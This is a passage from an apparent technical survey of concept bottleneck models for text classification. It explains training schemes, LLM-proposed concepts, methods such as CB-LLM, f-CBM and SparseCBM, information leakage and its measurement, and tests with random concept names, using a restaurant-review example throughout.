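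The owner might object that the soup was gazpacho, which is meant to be cold. An intervention, which means changing a concept score by hand and recomputing the label, tests how much this would change the result. Setting food to 0 gives a score of 0.7, a probability of 0.67 and the label "positive". The readout uses only the concept scores, so the complaint can still affect the label only if some of it has leaked into the service score.

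In two similar designs, changing a concept score doesn't reliably show how that concept affects the label. If a network predicts the concepts alongside the label, as SelfExplain does with its phrases, changing a concept score doesn't change the label. If the readout receives the text as well as the scores, changing the food score affects the label, but the complaint about the food is still in the text and can affect it too. Koh and colleagues call this second route a side channel. It can make up for an incomplete list of concepts, but changing one score then no longer isolates that concept's effect.

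An intervention on a concept also doesn't show what would happen if that concept changed in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts arthritis severity partly from swelling. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

The original design needs training examples with both concept scores and labels. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

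- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the readout learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns in the same way, but the readout then trains on the encoder's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts train together on a combined loss.

The joint loss for one example is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

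where the first term measures the error in the label and the others the errors in the individual concepts. With $\lambda$ near zero, the result is an ordinary neural network with one narrow layer. With a very large $\lambda$, joint training approaches sequential training.

Suppose the encoder gives food −0.5 where the annotators gave −1, and +0.5 where they gave +1. An independent readout has learned its weight of 0.9 from the annotators' scores, so the cold soup contributes −0.45 instead of −0.9. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this a train-test mismatch. A sequential readout learns a weight of 1.8 from the encoder's scores, which restores the contribution to −0.9. But if someone corrects the score from −0.5 to −1, the contribution doubles to −1.8. The sequential model is therefore better suited to its own encoder's scores, and the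 independent model to human corrections.

Joint training goes further by letting the encoder change what a score means if that helps predict the label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the trade-off as higher initial accuracy but less effective interventions. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the readout limits leakage but lowers accuracy.

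Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on images. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The error on the X-rays is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Training | X-rays: error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
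| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. A likely reason is that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts cover most of the information needed to predict it. A bottleneck model trained sequentially on about a quarter of the X-ray data also matched the ordinary network trained on all of it.

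Replacing just two predicted concepts with their annotated values reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training was slightly worse than the other methods without corrections but best when all ten concepts were corrected, which fits the example of the cautious encoder. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, supplying the correct concepts slightly increased the error. The model's scores no longer quite represented the concepts they were named after.

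In the X-ray task, interventions helped less when the readout was linear than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. This is a concern for text classifiers, since most bottleneck models for text use a linear readout for its easily read contributions.

A developer could instead leave an ordinary network unchanged and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts concepts from the network's internal numbers. On the bird data, probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe wouldn't allow an intervention, because the network doesn't use the probe's output to predict the label.

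### Concepts that people label

Few text datasets come with concept scores, but CEBaB (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a collection of short restaurant reviews, does. It has a star rating for each review and sentiment labels for four aspects of the visit: food, service, ambiance and noise. A bottleneck model trained on it can use the aspect labels as concepts and the rating as the label, so a complete explanation has only four contributions and a bias.

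CEBaB also contains reviews in which a person has changed one aspect, and these can be used to test the encoder. Suppose an editor changes the soup review to "The soup was hot and the waiter was kind". Food should rise from −1 to +1 and service should stay at +1, for an overall score of 1.6. If the encoder now gives service only 0.5, the overall score is 1.3. The waiter was equally kind in both versions, so the service value must depend partly on something other than how the waiter is described. An intervention on food would have missed this, because it skips the encoder.

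The obstacle is annotation, since someone has to judge every training text on every concept. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reduce this work in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* by combining human-annotated concepts with others that ChatGPT generates and labels. Their method still needs some human annotations to start from, which limits it to datasets that have them.

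### Concepts that a language model proposes and scores

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, hand the whole job to a large language model. Their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) gives each text a value from a fixed set for every concept, such as "positive", "negative" or "not mentioned" for food quality, and computes the label from these values with a linear layer. GPT-4 finds the concepts and scores the texts in a loop:

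1. The language model proposes a concept that should help to predict the label.
2. It reads each text and chooses the concept's value.
3. The linear layer trains on the values collected so far.
4. The texts with the highest loss go back to the language model, which uses them to propose further concepts.

For example, the first round might produce only the concept "food quality". The highest losses would then come from reviews that praise the food but give a low rating. If many of these mention a long wait, the language model can add "speed of service". The loop adds concepts where the current list fails, so the list can stay short.

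The language model still encodes the concepts after training, so classifying a new review requires asking it about food quality, speed of service and every other concept on the list. Encoding 250 texts with 10 concepts takes 2,500 questions, and encoding the 560,000 training texts of a larger experiment with its 476 concepts would take about 267 million.

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 text datasets they describe as diverse. *ClinStructor* (2025), which organises clinical notes into features, objects that the datasets were small, with about 250 examples each, and the tasks simple. It extracts all its features in one step to avoid repeated rounds. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* keeps the iterative search but treats the language model's proposals as prior guesses that the data can support or contradict. It reports higher accuracy than other interpretable models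 and, in some settings, than black-box models.

The wording of a concept matters too, because the language model has to apply the concept consistently. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses single adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and replies that counter it, whereas earlier methods used free-form descriptions. The paper argues that a language model can easily judge how well an adjective describes a text.

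### Cheaper scores from an embedding model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for the concepts but not for the scores. Their classifier, CB-LLM, needs only one ChatGPT query per class, which asks for typical concepts. These queries produced 208 concepts for SST-2 film reviews, 248 for Yelp reviews, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

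An embedding model $E$ then turns each concept and each text into a list of numbers. The score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is the dot product $E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$, which is high when the two are similar in meaning. Scoring one of the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, while labelling just 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

These scores are often inaccurate, so Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues correct them before training. If $y$ is the correct label of the text, the corrected score is

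$$s_j(x) = \begin{cases} E(c_j)\cdot E(x) & \text{if this is positive and } c_j \text{ belongs to class } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pretrained transformer such as RoBERTa, together with a new layer of one unit per concept, learns to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, the procedure sets negative outputs to zero and trains a linear readout on the rest, with a penalty that is mostly L1. New texts need neither ChatGPT nor the embedding model. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

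| Dataset | RoBERTa | CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | CB-LLM, corrected scores | Concepts labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 98.4 |

The last column is a stand-in for TBM and for Tan, Cheng and colleagues' method. It uses a smaller language model, Llama 3 8B, to label 1,000 texts per dataset. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues write that even the uncorrected CB-LLM significantly outperforms it, but in their own results this is true only for AG News.

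With corrected scores, CB-LLM is about as accurate as RoBERTa, but the correction puts the label into the scores used to train the encoder. Suppose the soup review has the label "negative" and initial scores of 0.6 for "bad food" and 0.5 for "friendly staff". The correction changes the "friendly staff" score to 0 because that concept comes from the list for positive reviews. This review therefore falsely teaches the encoder that the staff weren't friendly. Over many reviews, the unit named "friendly staff" is trained to respond to friendly staff only in positive reviews, which is close to learning the label.

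The uncorrected column is therefore better evidence of how well the concepts support classification when they keep their stated meanings. In that column, CB-LLM is four to five points less accurate than RoBERTa on three datasets and about one point less on DBpedia. Some of that gap may come from poor similarity scores instead of missing concepts, and the correction can't distinguish a poor score from a correct score for a concept that belongs to another class.

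Crowd workers rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that activated the concept most. CB-LLM with corrected scores averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for concepts labelled by Llama, although the two tied at 3.5 on film reviews. "Friendly staff" could be rated highly even if it fails on the soup review, because the texts that activate it most are probably enthusiastic reviews in which the staff really are friendly.

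A user can also change the whole classifier by removing a concept from the readout. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, reasoning that what counts as expensive varies between people and places. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as clearly expressing that something was overpriced. The remaining 21% may include errors by that model, or reviews where the unit responded to something other than price.

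### Letting a concept carry more than a number

A single score per concept can discard details that matter. "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind" and "We took the soup home, so it was cold, but the waiter was kind" might both score 1 for "bad food" and 1 for "good service". A fixed readout then gives both reviews the same label, although the second reviewer hardly blames the restaurant.

An earlier design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score and computes the label from these lists. This improves accuracy, but the individual numbers have no names, so a linear readout over them is no easier to interpret than one over BERT's output. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, use the embeddings only to choose the weights of a linear readout over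 the scores. For class $i$, their model, LICEM (L-ICEM in the 2024 paper), computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j \rho_i(\mathbf{c}_j)\,\hat{c}_j + \beta_i(\mathbf{c})$$

Here $\hat{c}_j$ is the score of concept $j$, between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ is its embedding. A neural network $\rho$ turns the embedding into a weight between −1 and 1, and another network, $\beta$, computes the bias from all the embeddings. With weights of −0.9 for "bad food" and +0.6 for "good service" and a bias of 0.1, the first review scores −0.2. If the embedding of "bad food" also encodes that the customer took the soup home, its weight could be −0.2, and the second review would score 0.5.

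As in a self-explaining neural network, the sum for each review is exact but doesn't show why "bad food" counted less in the second review. The networks could set every concept weight to zero and put the entire prediction into the bias. Interventions also remove less of a concept's influence than they would with fixed weights. Setting "bad food" to 0 removes its term, but the bias and the weight of "good service" still come from embeddings that may contain the complaint.

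De Santis and colleagues can train LICEM on human concept labels, on labels from a language model, or without a separate concept-training step. In the last case, the language model Mixtral 8x7B scores the concepts and supplies the text representation, so only the networks that produce the embeddings, weights and bias need training. They tested their models on CEBaB, drug reviews, Italian texts labelled for emotions, and posts about depression. The depression posts had no concept labels, so the language model proposed six concepts, including hopelessness, fatigue and loss of interest.

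They report accuracy comparable to that of a black-box model, a few trained layers on top of a text encoder, which never had the best result in their main comparison. On some datasets, Mixtral's scores also agreed with the human concept labels better than the scores of supervised bottleneck models trained on all the available labels. So familiar concepts such as service may no longer need human annotation, although someone still has to check that the language model applies the concept names correctly.

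### Concepts that the network learns and people name later

All of these methods start with a list of named concepts. A model can instead learn whatever intermediate features help it predict the label, and people can name them afterwards. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) combines this idea with word selection. For each concept, the model picks a short run of consecutive words and decides from that excerpt whether the concept is present. It then computes the label from these yes-or-no answers alone. Training encourages the excerpts for one concept to resemble each other and to differ from those for other concepts. If the excerpts for concept 3 include "soup was cold" and "steak was tough", a reader can name the concept "bad food".

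*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) learns concepts at several depths of a transformer instead of from excerpts. In its RoBERTa classifiers, a small network at each of the 12 layers turns every word's vector into 56 numbers. A gate between 0 and 1 can suppress any of these numbers for a particular word. The model then takes a weighted average over the words, which gives 12 × 56 = 672 concept activations for the text. RoBERTa's vector for a word has 768 numbers, so the bottleneck isn't especially narrow. Extra loss terms penalize the model for using many concepts at once and for learning concepts that duplicate each other.

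To score label $k$, the model takes a weighted average over the layers and applies a linear readout. Once it has computed the layer weights for a text, concept $j$ at layer $\ell$ contributes

$$a_{k,\ell}\; c_{\ell,j}\; w_{k,j}$$

where $a$ is the layer's weight, $c$ the concept's activation and $w$ its readout weight. Activations can be negative. With a layer weight of 0.3, an activation of −2 and a readout weight of −1.5, the contribution is +0.9. A concept may therefore need two names, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

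After training, two language models propose names based on the phrases and texts that activate a concept, and a third chooses between them. Ranjbar and colleagues checked the names of 100 concepts for each of three tasks, using automated judges that saw the evidence but not the labels. The judges accepted 65% of the names under a strict standard and 71% under a looser one. One rejected name was "Politics", for a concept whose evidence was mostly about sports teams and injuries. The classifier doesn't use the names, so a wrong name doesn't affect its accuracy and can go unnoticed. No people checked the names, and language models may accept some that a person would reject.

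The table compares the classifiers with ordinary fine-tuned networks. For the last column, the developers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the task, then froze it and trained only the concepts and the readout.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | Gated Concept Adapters | With a frozen, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (28 emotions) | Macro F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| AG News (4 topics) | Accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
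| Toxic comments | F1 on the main label | 71.6 | 70.8 | – |

Putting named concepts between the text and the label lowers F1 only slightly where the labels are few and broad. On the toxic comments, where the encoder is ModernBERT, the average F1 over six labels fell from 59.4 to 57.9. On GoEmotions, most of the loss comes from rare emotions. F1 fell by an average of 12 points for labels with fewer than 100 test examples, compared with three points for the most frequent labels.

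Freezing a fine-tuned encoder recovers most of the lost performance on GoEmotions, but the same procedure scored only 38.0 with an encoder that had never trained on the task. The encoder therefore learns most of what the classifier needs during ordinary fine-tuning, before the model has any concepts. The concepts then describe what a black box has already extracted from the text.

### Removing the concepts that mattered most

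Ranjbar and colleagues test whether a prediction relies on the concepts in its explanation by deleting some of them. For each correct label, they set the ten concepts with the largest positive contributions to zero, recompute the output and record how far the label's probability drops. They then delete ten randomly chosen concepts for comparison.

On GoEmotions, the probability fell by 0.283 with the targeted deletion and by 0.001 with the random one. In one comment, the writer laughed at someone's last name but also said they loved it. Deleting the concepts that supported the label "amusement" lowered its probability for that comment from 0.87 to 0.11. On the toxic comments, the probability of the main label fell by an average of 0.347 with the targeted deletion and 0.003 with the random one.

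The gap confirms that the model uses the concepts to compute the label. But the additive readout makes a good result likely whatever the concepts mean, as in the deletion test for self-explaining neural networks. Suppose ten of the 672 concepts contribute +0.3 each, the others cancel out and the bias is −1. The score is then 2 and the probability 0.88. Removing those ten concepts lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Removing ten random concepts lowers the score by about 0.04 on average, because most random selections include none of the important ones. This example leaves out the layer weights, which the real model recomputes after each deletion.

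A control experiment makes the same point. Ranjbar and colleagues trained the same architecture without the loss terms that are meant to produce distinct and selective concepts. The gap between targeted and random deletion was:

| Version | GoEmotions | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Concept Adapters | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Same architecture, no concept losses | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Frozen, fine-tuned encoder | 0.46 | 0.43 |

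The concept losses made the gap far larger on AG News, but on GoEmotions the gap was larger without them, even though the concepts then duplicated each other more. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures reliance on the selected dimensions, not whether each one is a meaningful concept. Readers have to judge that from the names, about a third of which failed the strict check.

The learned concepts can still be useful for changing the classifier's behaviour. In another experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues tried to make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They froze the model and trained only a multiplier for each concept and label, plus a small adjustment to the bias. The average change in the toxicity score when one group's name replaced another's fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while F1 on the main label fell from 70.8 to 69.8. The training didn't use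 the concept names, so nobody had to understand the concepts to make this change.

### How the encoder arrives at a score

Named concepts let a reader tell whether a mistake comes from the concept scores or from the weights that turn them into a label. If the soup review gets +1 for food, the encoder has scored it incorrectly. If it correctly gets −1 for food and +1 for service but the label seems wrong, the problem is in the weights. Ranjbar and colleagues' model classified the comment "What a load of rubbish!" as toxic with a probability of 0.93, based on concepts associated with negative or dismissive language. The comment is dismissive, so the model's mistake is probably to treat dismissiveness as toxicity.

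A mistake in the encoder is harder to trace. In every model in this section, a neural network produces the concept scores, either a fine-tuned transformer or a language model answering questions. The reader can compare a score of −1 for food with the review, but can't see how the network calculated it. EDUCE narrows the search to a short excerpt, but how it gets from the excerpt to a yes-or-no answer is still opaque.

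Concept encoders can learn shortcuts, just as ordinary classifiers do. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same type of place during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, so predicting concepts first made the model more robust. But they also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs. The artificial images may explain some of these errors, but the encoder had probably also learned to use the background as a clue to features that don't depend on it, such as wing colour. A text encoder could do the same with the name of a restaurant chain if most complaints about food in its training data concerned that chain. A review that mentioned the chain and praised its soup might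 then receive −1 for food, and the readout would add that wrong value to the overall score.

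## Leakage, missing concepts and the use of sparsity

Concept scores can mislead a reader even when the encoder gets every concept right. Take two reviews that differ only in their endings: "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind, and we'll be back" and "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind, and we won't be back". The first has the label "positive" and the second "negative". An annotator would answer yes to "complains about the food" for both, and the encoder agrees, with scores of 0.71 and 0.94. Both reviews get the same score for service, so only the food score can separate them. With invented weights, and with the service contribution included in the constant, the readout could be

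$$\text{score} = 16.5 - 20 \times \text{food}$$

This gives the first review a score of 2.3 and a 0.91 probability of being positive, and the second a score of −2.3 and a probability of 0.09. Both labels are right, but only because the decimals of the food score reveal whether the customer will return, which has nothing to do with food. This is an example of leakage, where concept scores carry information about the label that isn't part of the concepts' stated meaning.

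The explanation is now misleading. Food contributes −14.2 to the first review and −18.8 to the second, as if the second customer had minded the cold soup more. Interventions also go wrong. If someone corrects the first review's food score from 0.71 to 1, the overall score falls to −3.5 and the label changes to "negative". This kind of leakage could explain why one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained X-ray models did slightly worse when given the correct concepts.

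### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, traces the early evidence of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate which parts of an input matter to a network, and found that accurate concept encoders may also rely on features other than those of the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores, such as probabilities, can let a readout use information about other concepts or the label.

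Later work measures leakage with mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $y$ before knowing anything else. If $c_i$ is the reference value of concept $i$, usually an annotation, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the encoder's score, then Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute

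$$\text{task leakage of concept } i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\; 0\big\}$$

a measure they take from Parisini and colleagues (2025). Suppose half of all reviews are positive, so that $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Half of the reviews complain about the food, and of these, 25% are positive, compared with 75% of the rest. Knowing whether a review really complains about the food then provides 0.19 bits about the label. If the encoder's food score allows a readout to guess the label correctly 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly, the score provides 0.53 bits. Task leakage is the difference, 0.34.

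A similar formula measures inter-concept leakage. It takes the mutual information between two predicted scores, subtracts the mutual information between the corresponding reference values, and divides by a measure of how much the predicted scores vary. Inter-concept leakage is high if, for example, the predicted food and service scores are more strongly related than actual complaints about food and service are.

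Both measures depend on the reference values. If annotators can only answer yes or no, a score that correctly distinguishes a mild complaint about food from a furious one will count as leaking, although the extra information is about food. Reference values can also hide leakage, which is a more serious error. CB-LLM's correction sets "friendly staff" to zero in every negative review. This puts the label into the reference values, so an encoder that reproduced them perfectly would have a task leakage of zero.

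### Why missing concepts encourage leakage

The two restaurant reviews have different labels because of something the concept list doesn't cover. A list is complete if the text contains no further information about the label once the concepts are known, that is, if $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. If the list is incomplete, joint training rewards the encoder for passing on the missing information some other way.

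Suppose the encoder scores only the food concept and gives both reviews 0.94. The readout can't distinguish them, so its best prediction is 0.5 for each, with an average label loss of 0.69. Lowering the first score to 0.71 lets the readout separate the reviews, which reduces the label loss to 0.10 and raises the concept loss only from 0.06 to 0.20. Leaking therefore lowers the joint loss unless $\lambda$, the weight of the concept loss, is above about 4.3.

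Even a higher $\lambda$ may not prevent leakage. With scores of 0.93 and 0.95, the concept loss is practically the same as for scores that reflect only the concept, and a readout weight of −230 instead of −20 separates the reviews just as well. If the readout weights are unrestricted, tiny differences in the scores can therefore encode the label with almost no increase in concept loss. Adding the concept "plans to return" would remove the need for leakage, because the classifier could then get both labels right from scores that reflect only the concepts.

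Complete lists of concepts are hard to obtain. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that annotating many concepts is expensive and that nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Language models can generate long lists, but bottleneck models built on them still tend to be less accurate than black-box models, which suggests that the lists are incomplete.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 gives "hard" concepts. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that strictly discrete values, and training that keeps the concepts separate, can reduce leakage. Both restaurant reviews now have a food score of 1, so the readout must give them the same label and get one wrong. Hard concepts can still leak the label. An encoder with 200 concepts could falsely answer yes to "mentions parking" in every positive review.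 That is one wrong answer in 200, so its concept accuracy could still be 99.5%.

Independent training fits the readout to the annotated concepts, so the readout can't learn to use extra information in the encoder's decimal scores. This again lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes the Minimal CBM, which constrains the encoder's output instead. Like an ordinary bottleneck model, it predicts each concept from its own part of that output, but it also predicts that part from the concept. Both reviews have the answer "yes", so the predicted score is the same for both, and their actual scores of 0.71 and 0.94 can't both match it.

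With a side channel, the explanation might list −0.9 for food, +0.6 for service and +1.5 for an unnamed remainder. The reader can see that something other than food and service determined the label, but not what it was.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, which tries to make the list of concepts complete. A small language model produces the concept labels, so the method needs neither human annotation nor a large language model. It then adds concepts step by step, choosing ones that matter for the task and that the encoder can identify. Bhan and colleagues report better completeness and concept detection than competing methods. According to Moreau and colleagues, CT-CBM also uses a side channel during training to absorb what the concepts don't capture, then removes it so that the final prediction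 depends only on the concepts. This works only if the missing information goes into the side channel and stays out of the concept scores.

### Training a classifier to leak less

Moreau and colleagues' own model, f-CBM, adds a penalty for task leakage to the training loss. It estimates how much a score reveals about the label by comparing how common the score is in the text's class with how common it is in the whole dataset. If half of all reviews are negative and scores near 0.94 occur only in negative reviews, those scores are twice as common there as overall. Each contributes ln 2 = 0.69, the most that a score can reveal about two equally common labels. The penalty is the difference between the estimates for the predicted and reference scores, divided by $H(y)$ and then squared. Because of the squaring, a score is also penalized for containing less information about the label than the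 reference does.

The model also replaces the readout's weights with a single-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each pair of concept and class. The readout still adds up the concepts' contributions, but a concept's contribution can level off at high scores. A plain weighted sum may be too rigid to fit the labels, which is another possible cause of leakage from the encoder.

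Moreau and colleagues tested f-CBM on two text datasets, AG News and DBpedia, using CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. The "label-free" model in the table is an adaptation of CB-LLM and a similar image model. Accuracy is in per cent, and lower leakage is better:

| Model | AG News: accuracy | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | DBpedia: accuracy | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
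|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.6 | – | – | 100.0 | – | – |
| Independent training | 86.6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 97.3 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Label-free | 91.0 | 0.212 | 0.050 | 99.2 | 0.383 | 0.162 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0 | 0.244 | 0.059 | 99.3 | 0.448 | 0.191 |
| f-CBM | 90.6 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 99.2 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Independent training keeps leakage low but loses four points of accuracy on AG News. CT-CBM is as accurate as the black box there but leaks heavily, so its temporary side channel evidently didn't keep extra information out of the scores. f-CBM comes close to the black box's accuracy with very little measured leakage. Bhan, Choho and Moreau worked on both CT-CBM and f-CBM, so the criticism of CT-CBM comes partly from its own developers, though they had to adapt CT-CBM to CLIP.

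Some of these numbers should be treated with caution. The results for independent training on DBpedia are identical to those on a third dataset, N24News, possibly because of a copying error. With a larger version of CLIP, CT-CBM's task leakage on DBpedia was only 0.089. In another comparison, Moreau and colleagues report that adding f-CBM's components raised CT-CBM's accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a starting accuracy of 99.3%.

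The comparison also favours f-CBM because f-CBM is trained to minimise the quantity that the test measures. Interventions are a more independent check. Moreau and colleagues ran them on N24News, which pairs news articles with photographs, by replacing predicted concept scores with the reference values, a few at a time. Only f-CBM's accuracy improved consistently. CT-CBM became less accurate, as expected from the soup example, and the label-free model hardly changed. The independently trained model improved at first and then got slightly worse, which is surprising because its readout was trained on reference values.

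The same dataset has a clear example of leakage. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles about technology, music and food, although none of these subjects has much to do with athletics. Later, once the concept predictions were more accurate and the leakage penalty had taken effect, the three sets of scores had nearly merged.

### Bottlenecks made of random words

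A bottleneck can completely fail to restrict the classifier when both of its steps are linear. Suppose a frozen network represents each text by two numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two meaningless concepts have the scores $e_1 + e_2$ and $e_1 - e_2$. Half the sum of the scores is $e_1$, and half their difference is $e_2$. A linear readout can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on the original numbers, whatever the concepts are called.

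In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Linear bottleneck models reached more than 85% accuracy even when their concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs". Adding a ReLU step inside the concept encoder prevents the readout from undoing the encoder's calculation. With this step, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

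A sparse readout makes such reconstruction harder. In the two-number example, a readout that can use only one concept can't isolate $e_1$. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use an elastic-net penalty, which combines the L1 penalty with a charge for squared weights:

$$R = 0.99 \sum |w| + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum w^2$$

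This also heavily penalizes the large weights needed to magnify tiny differences between scores. Separating food scores of 0.93 and 0.95 took a weight of −230, which carries a penalty of nearly 500, compared with about 22 for a weight of −20.

An earlier measure, the number of effective concepts, counts the average number of non-zero weights per class. Holding it at five in a three-class problem limits the whole model to 15 concepts, even if different texts in the same class need different explanations. De Santis, Tong and colleagues instead count contributions to individual predictions. If $u_1 \geq u_2 \geq \dots$ are the absolute sizes of the $K$ contributions to a class score, the number of contributing concepts is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

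$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_s \;\geq\; 0.95 \sum_{s=1}^{K} u_s$$

averaged over classes and examples. For contributions of +3.0, −1.5, +0.9, +0.4, +0.1 and −0.1, the absolute sizes add up to 6.0. The first three cover 5.4 and the first four 5.8, so the count is four. Developers adjust the penalty until the average count reaches a target such as five. A short list can still omit what decided the label, because the remaining 5% can tip the balance when the large contributions nearly cancel out.

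De Santis, Tong and colleagues tested whether such a cap stops leakage by replacing concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza". A model then labelled bird photographs according to whether each phrase applied. The existing method VLG-CBM labels a concept only on photographs of the species it has assigned that concept to. With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to black-box accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that can be present in only one species is almost the same as the species label, so the cap can't stop the leakage. CB-LLM's correction has a similar weakness.

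When the annotation ignored the species, accuracy with random phrases fell substantially. De Santis, Tong and colleagues' own method, which takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, did better with real concepts than with random phrases when three to five concepts contributed, but about equally well with either when ten or more did. Even with a cap on the number of contributing concepts, random phrases gave far higher accuracy than guessing, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues conclude that a cap doesn't eliminate leakage.

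The scores for the random phrases may have contained some real information. A model asked which birds look like "bird pizza" might consistently pick reddish ones, and colour helps to identify a species. For a reader, this would be no better than leakage, because the phrase is meaningless and the explanation still misstates what the classifier used.

These experiments used images, but the algebra is the same for text. A developer could run the test on a review classifier by replacing the concept "complains about the food" with a random phrase and repeating the annotation and training. If accuracy hardly changes, the original concept names don't explain the classifier's performance.

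### A separate subnetwork for each concept

*Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SparseCBM, which applies sparsity to the encoder instead of the readout. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the same transformer weights produce every concept score. SparseCBM gives each concept its own mask of zeros and ones, which switches off most of those weights. With $K$ concepts, each mask keeps at most $1/K$ of the weights, so each of the four concepts in the CEBaB restaurant reviews uses at most a quarter of them.

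The method prunes the weights whose removal should increase the training loss least. Ignoring interactions with other weights, removing a weight of size $w$ increases the loss by an estimated $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. Removing a weight of 0.10 with a curvature of 2 would increase the loss by an estimated 0.010, while removing one of 0.05 with a curvature of 20 would increase it by 0.025, so the method would prune the larger weight first.

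Tan, Chen and colleagues report that SparseCBM matches or exceeds the accuracy of ordinary bottleneck models on both concepts and labels, and is only slightly less accurate on labels than a standard fine-tuned network. They don't report leakage, and the design allows it. The subnetworks overlap, each one receives the whole review, and the loss that guides the pruning includes the label error. The food subnetwork can therefore still learn from "we won't be back". The masks show which weights produce the food score, but a reader can't tell from a map of several million weights what those weights detect.

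When SparseCBM gets a food score wrong, its food mask can be changed by switching off about 1% of the weights and switching on an equal number. Correcting the score by hand leaves the encoder unchanged, so it will make the same mistake on the same review again. On CEBaB, changing the masks improved the accuracy of both concept and label predictions. However, someone has to supply the correct concept, and a mask adjusted to fix one review could affect predictions for others.

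### The argument for allowing some leakage

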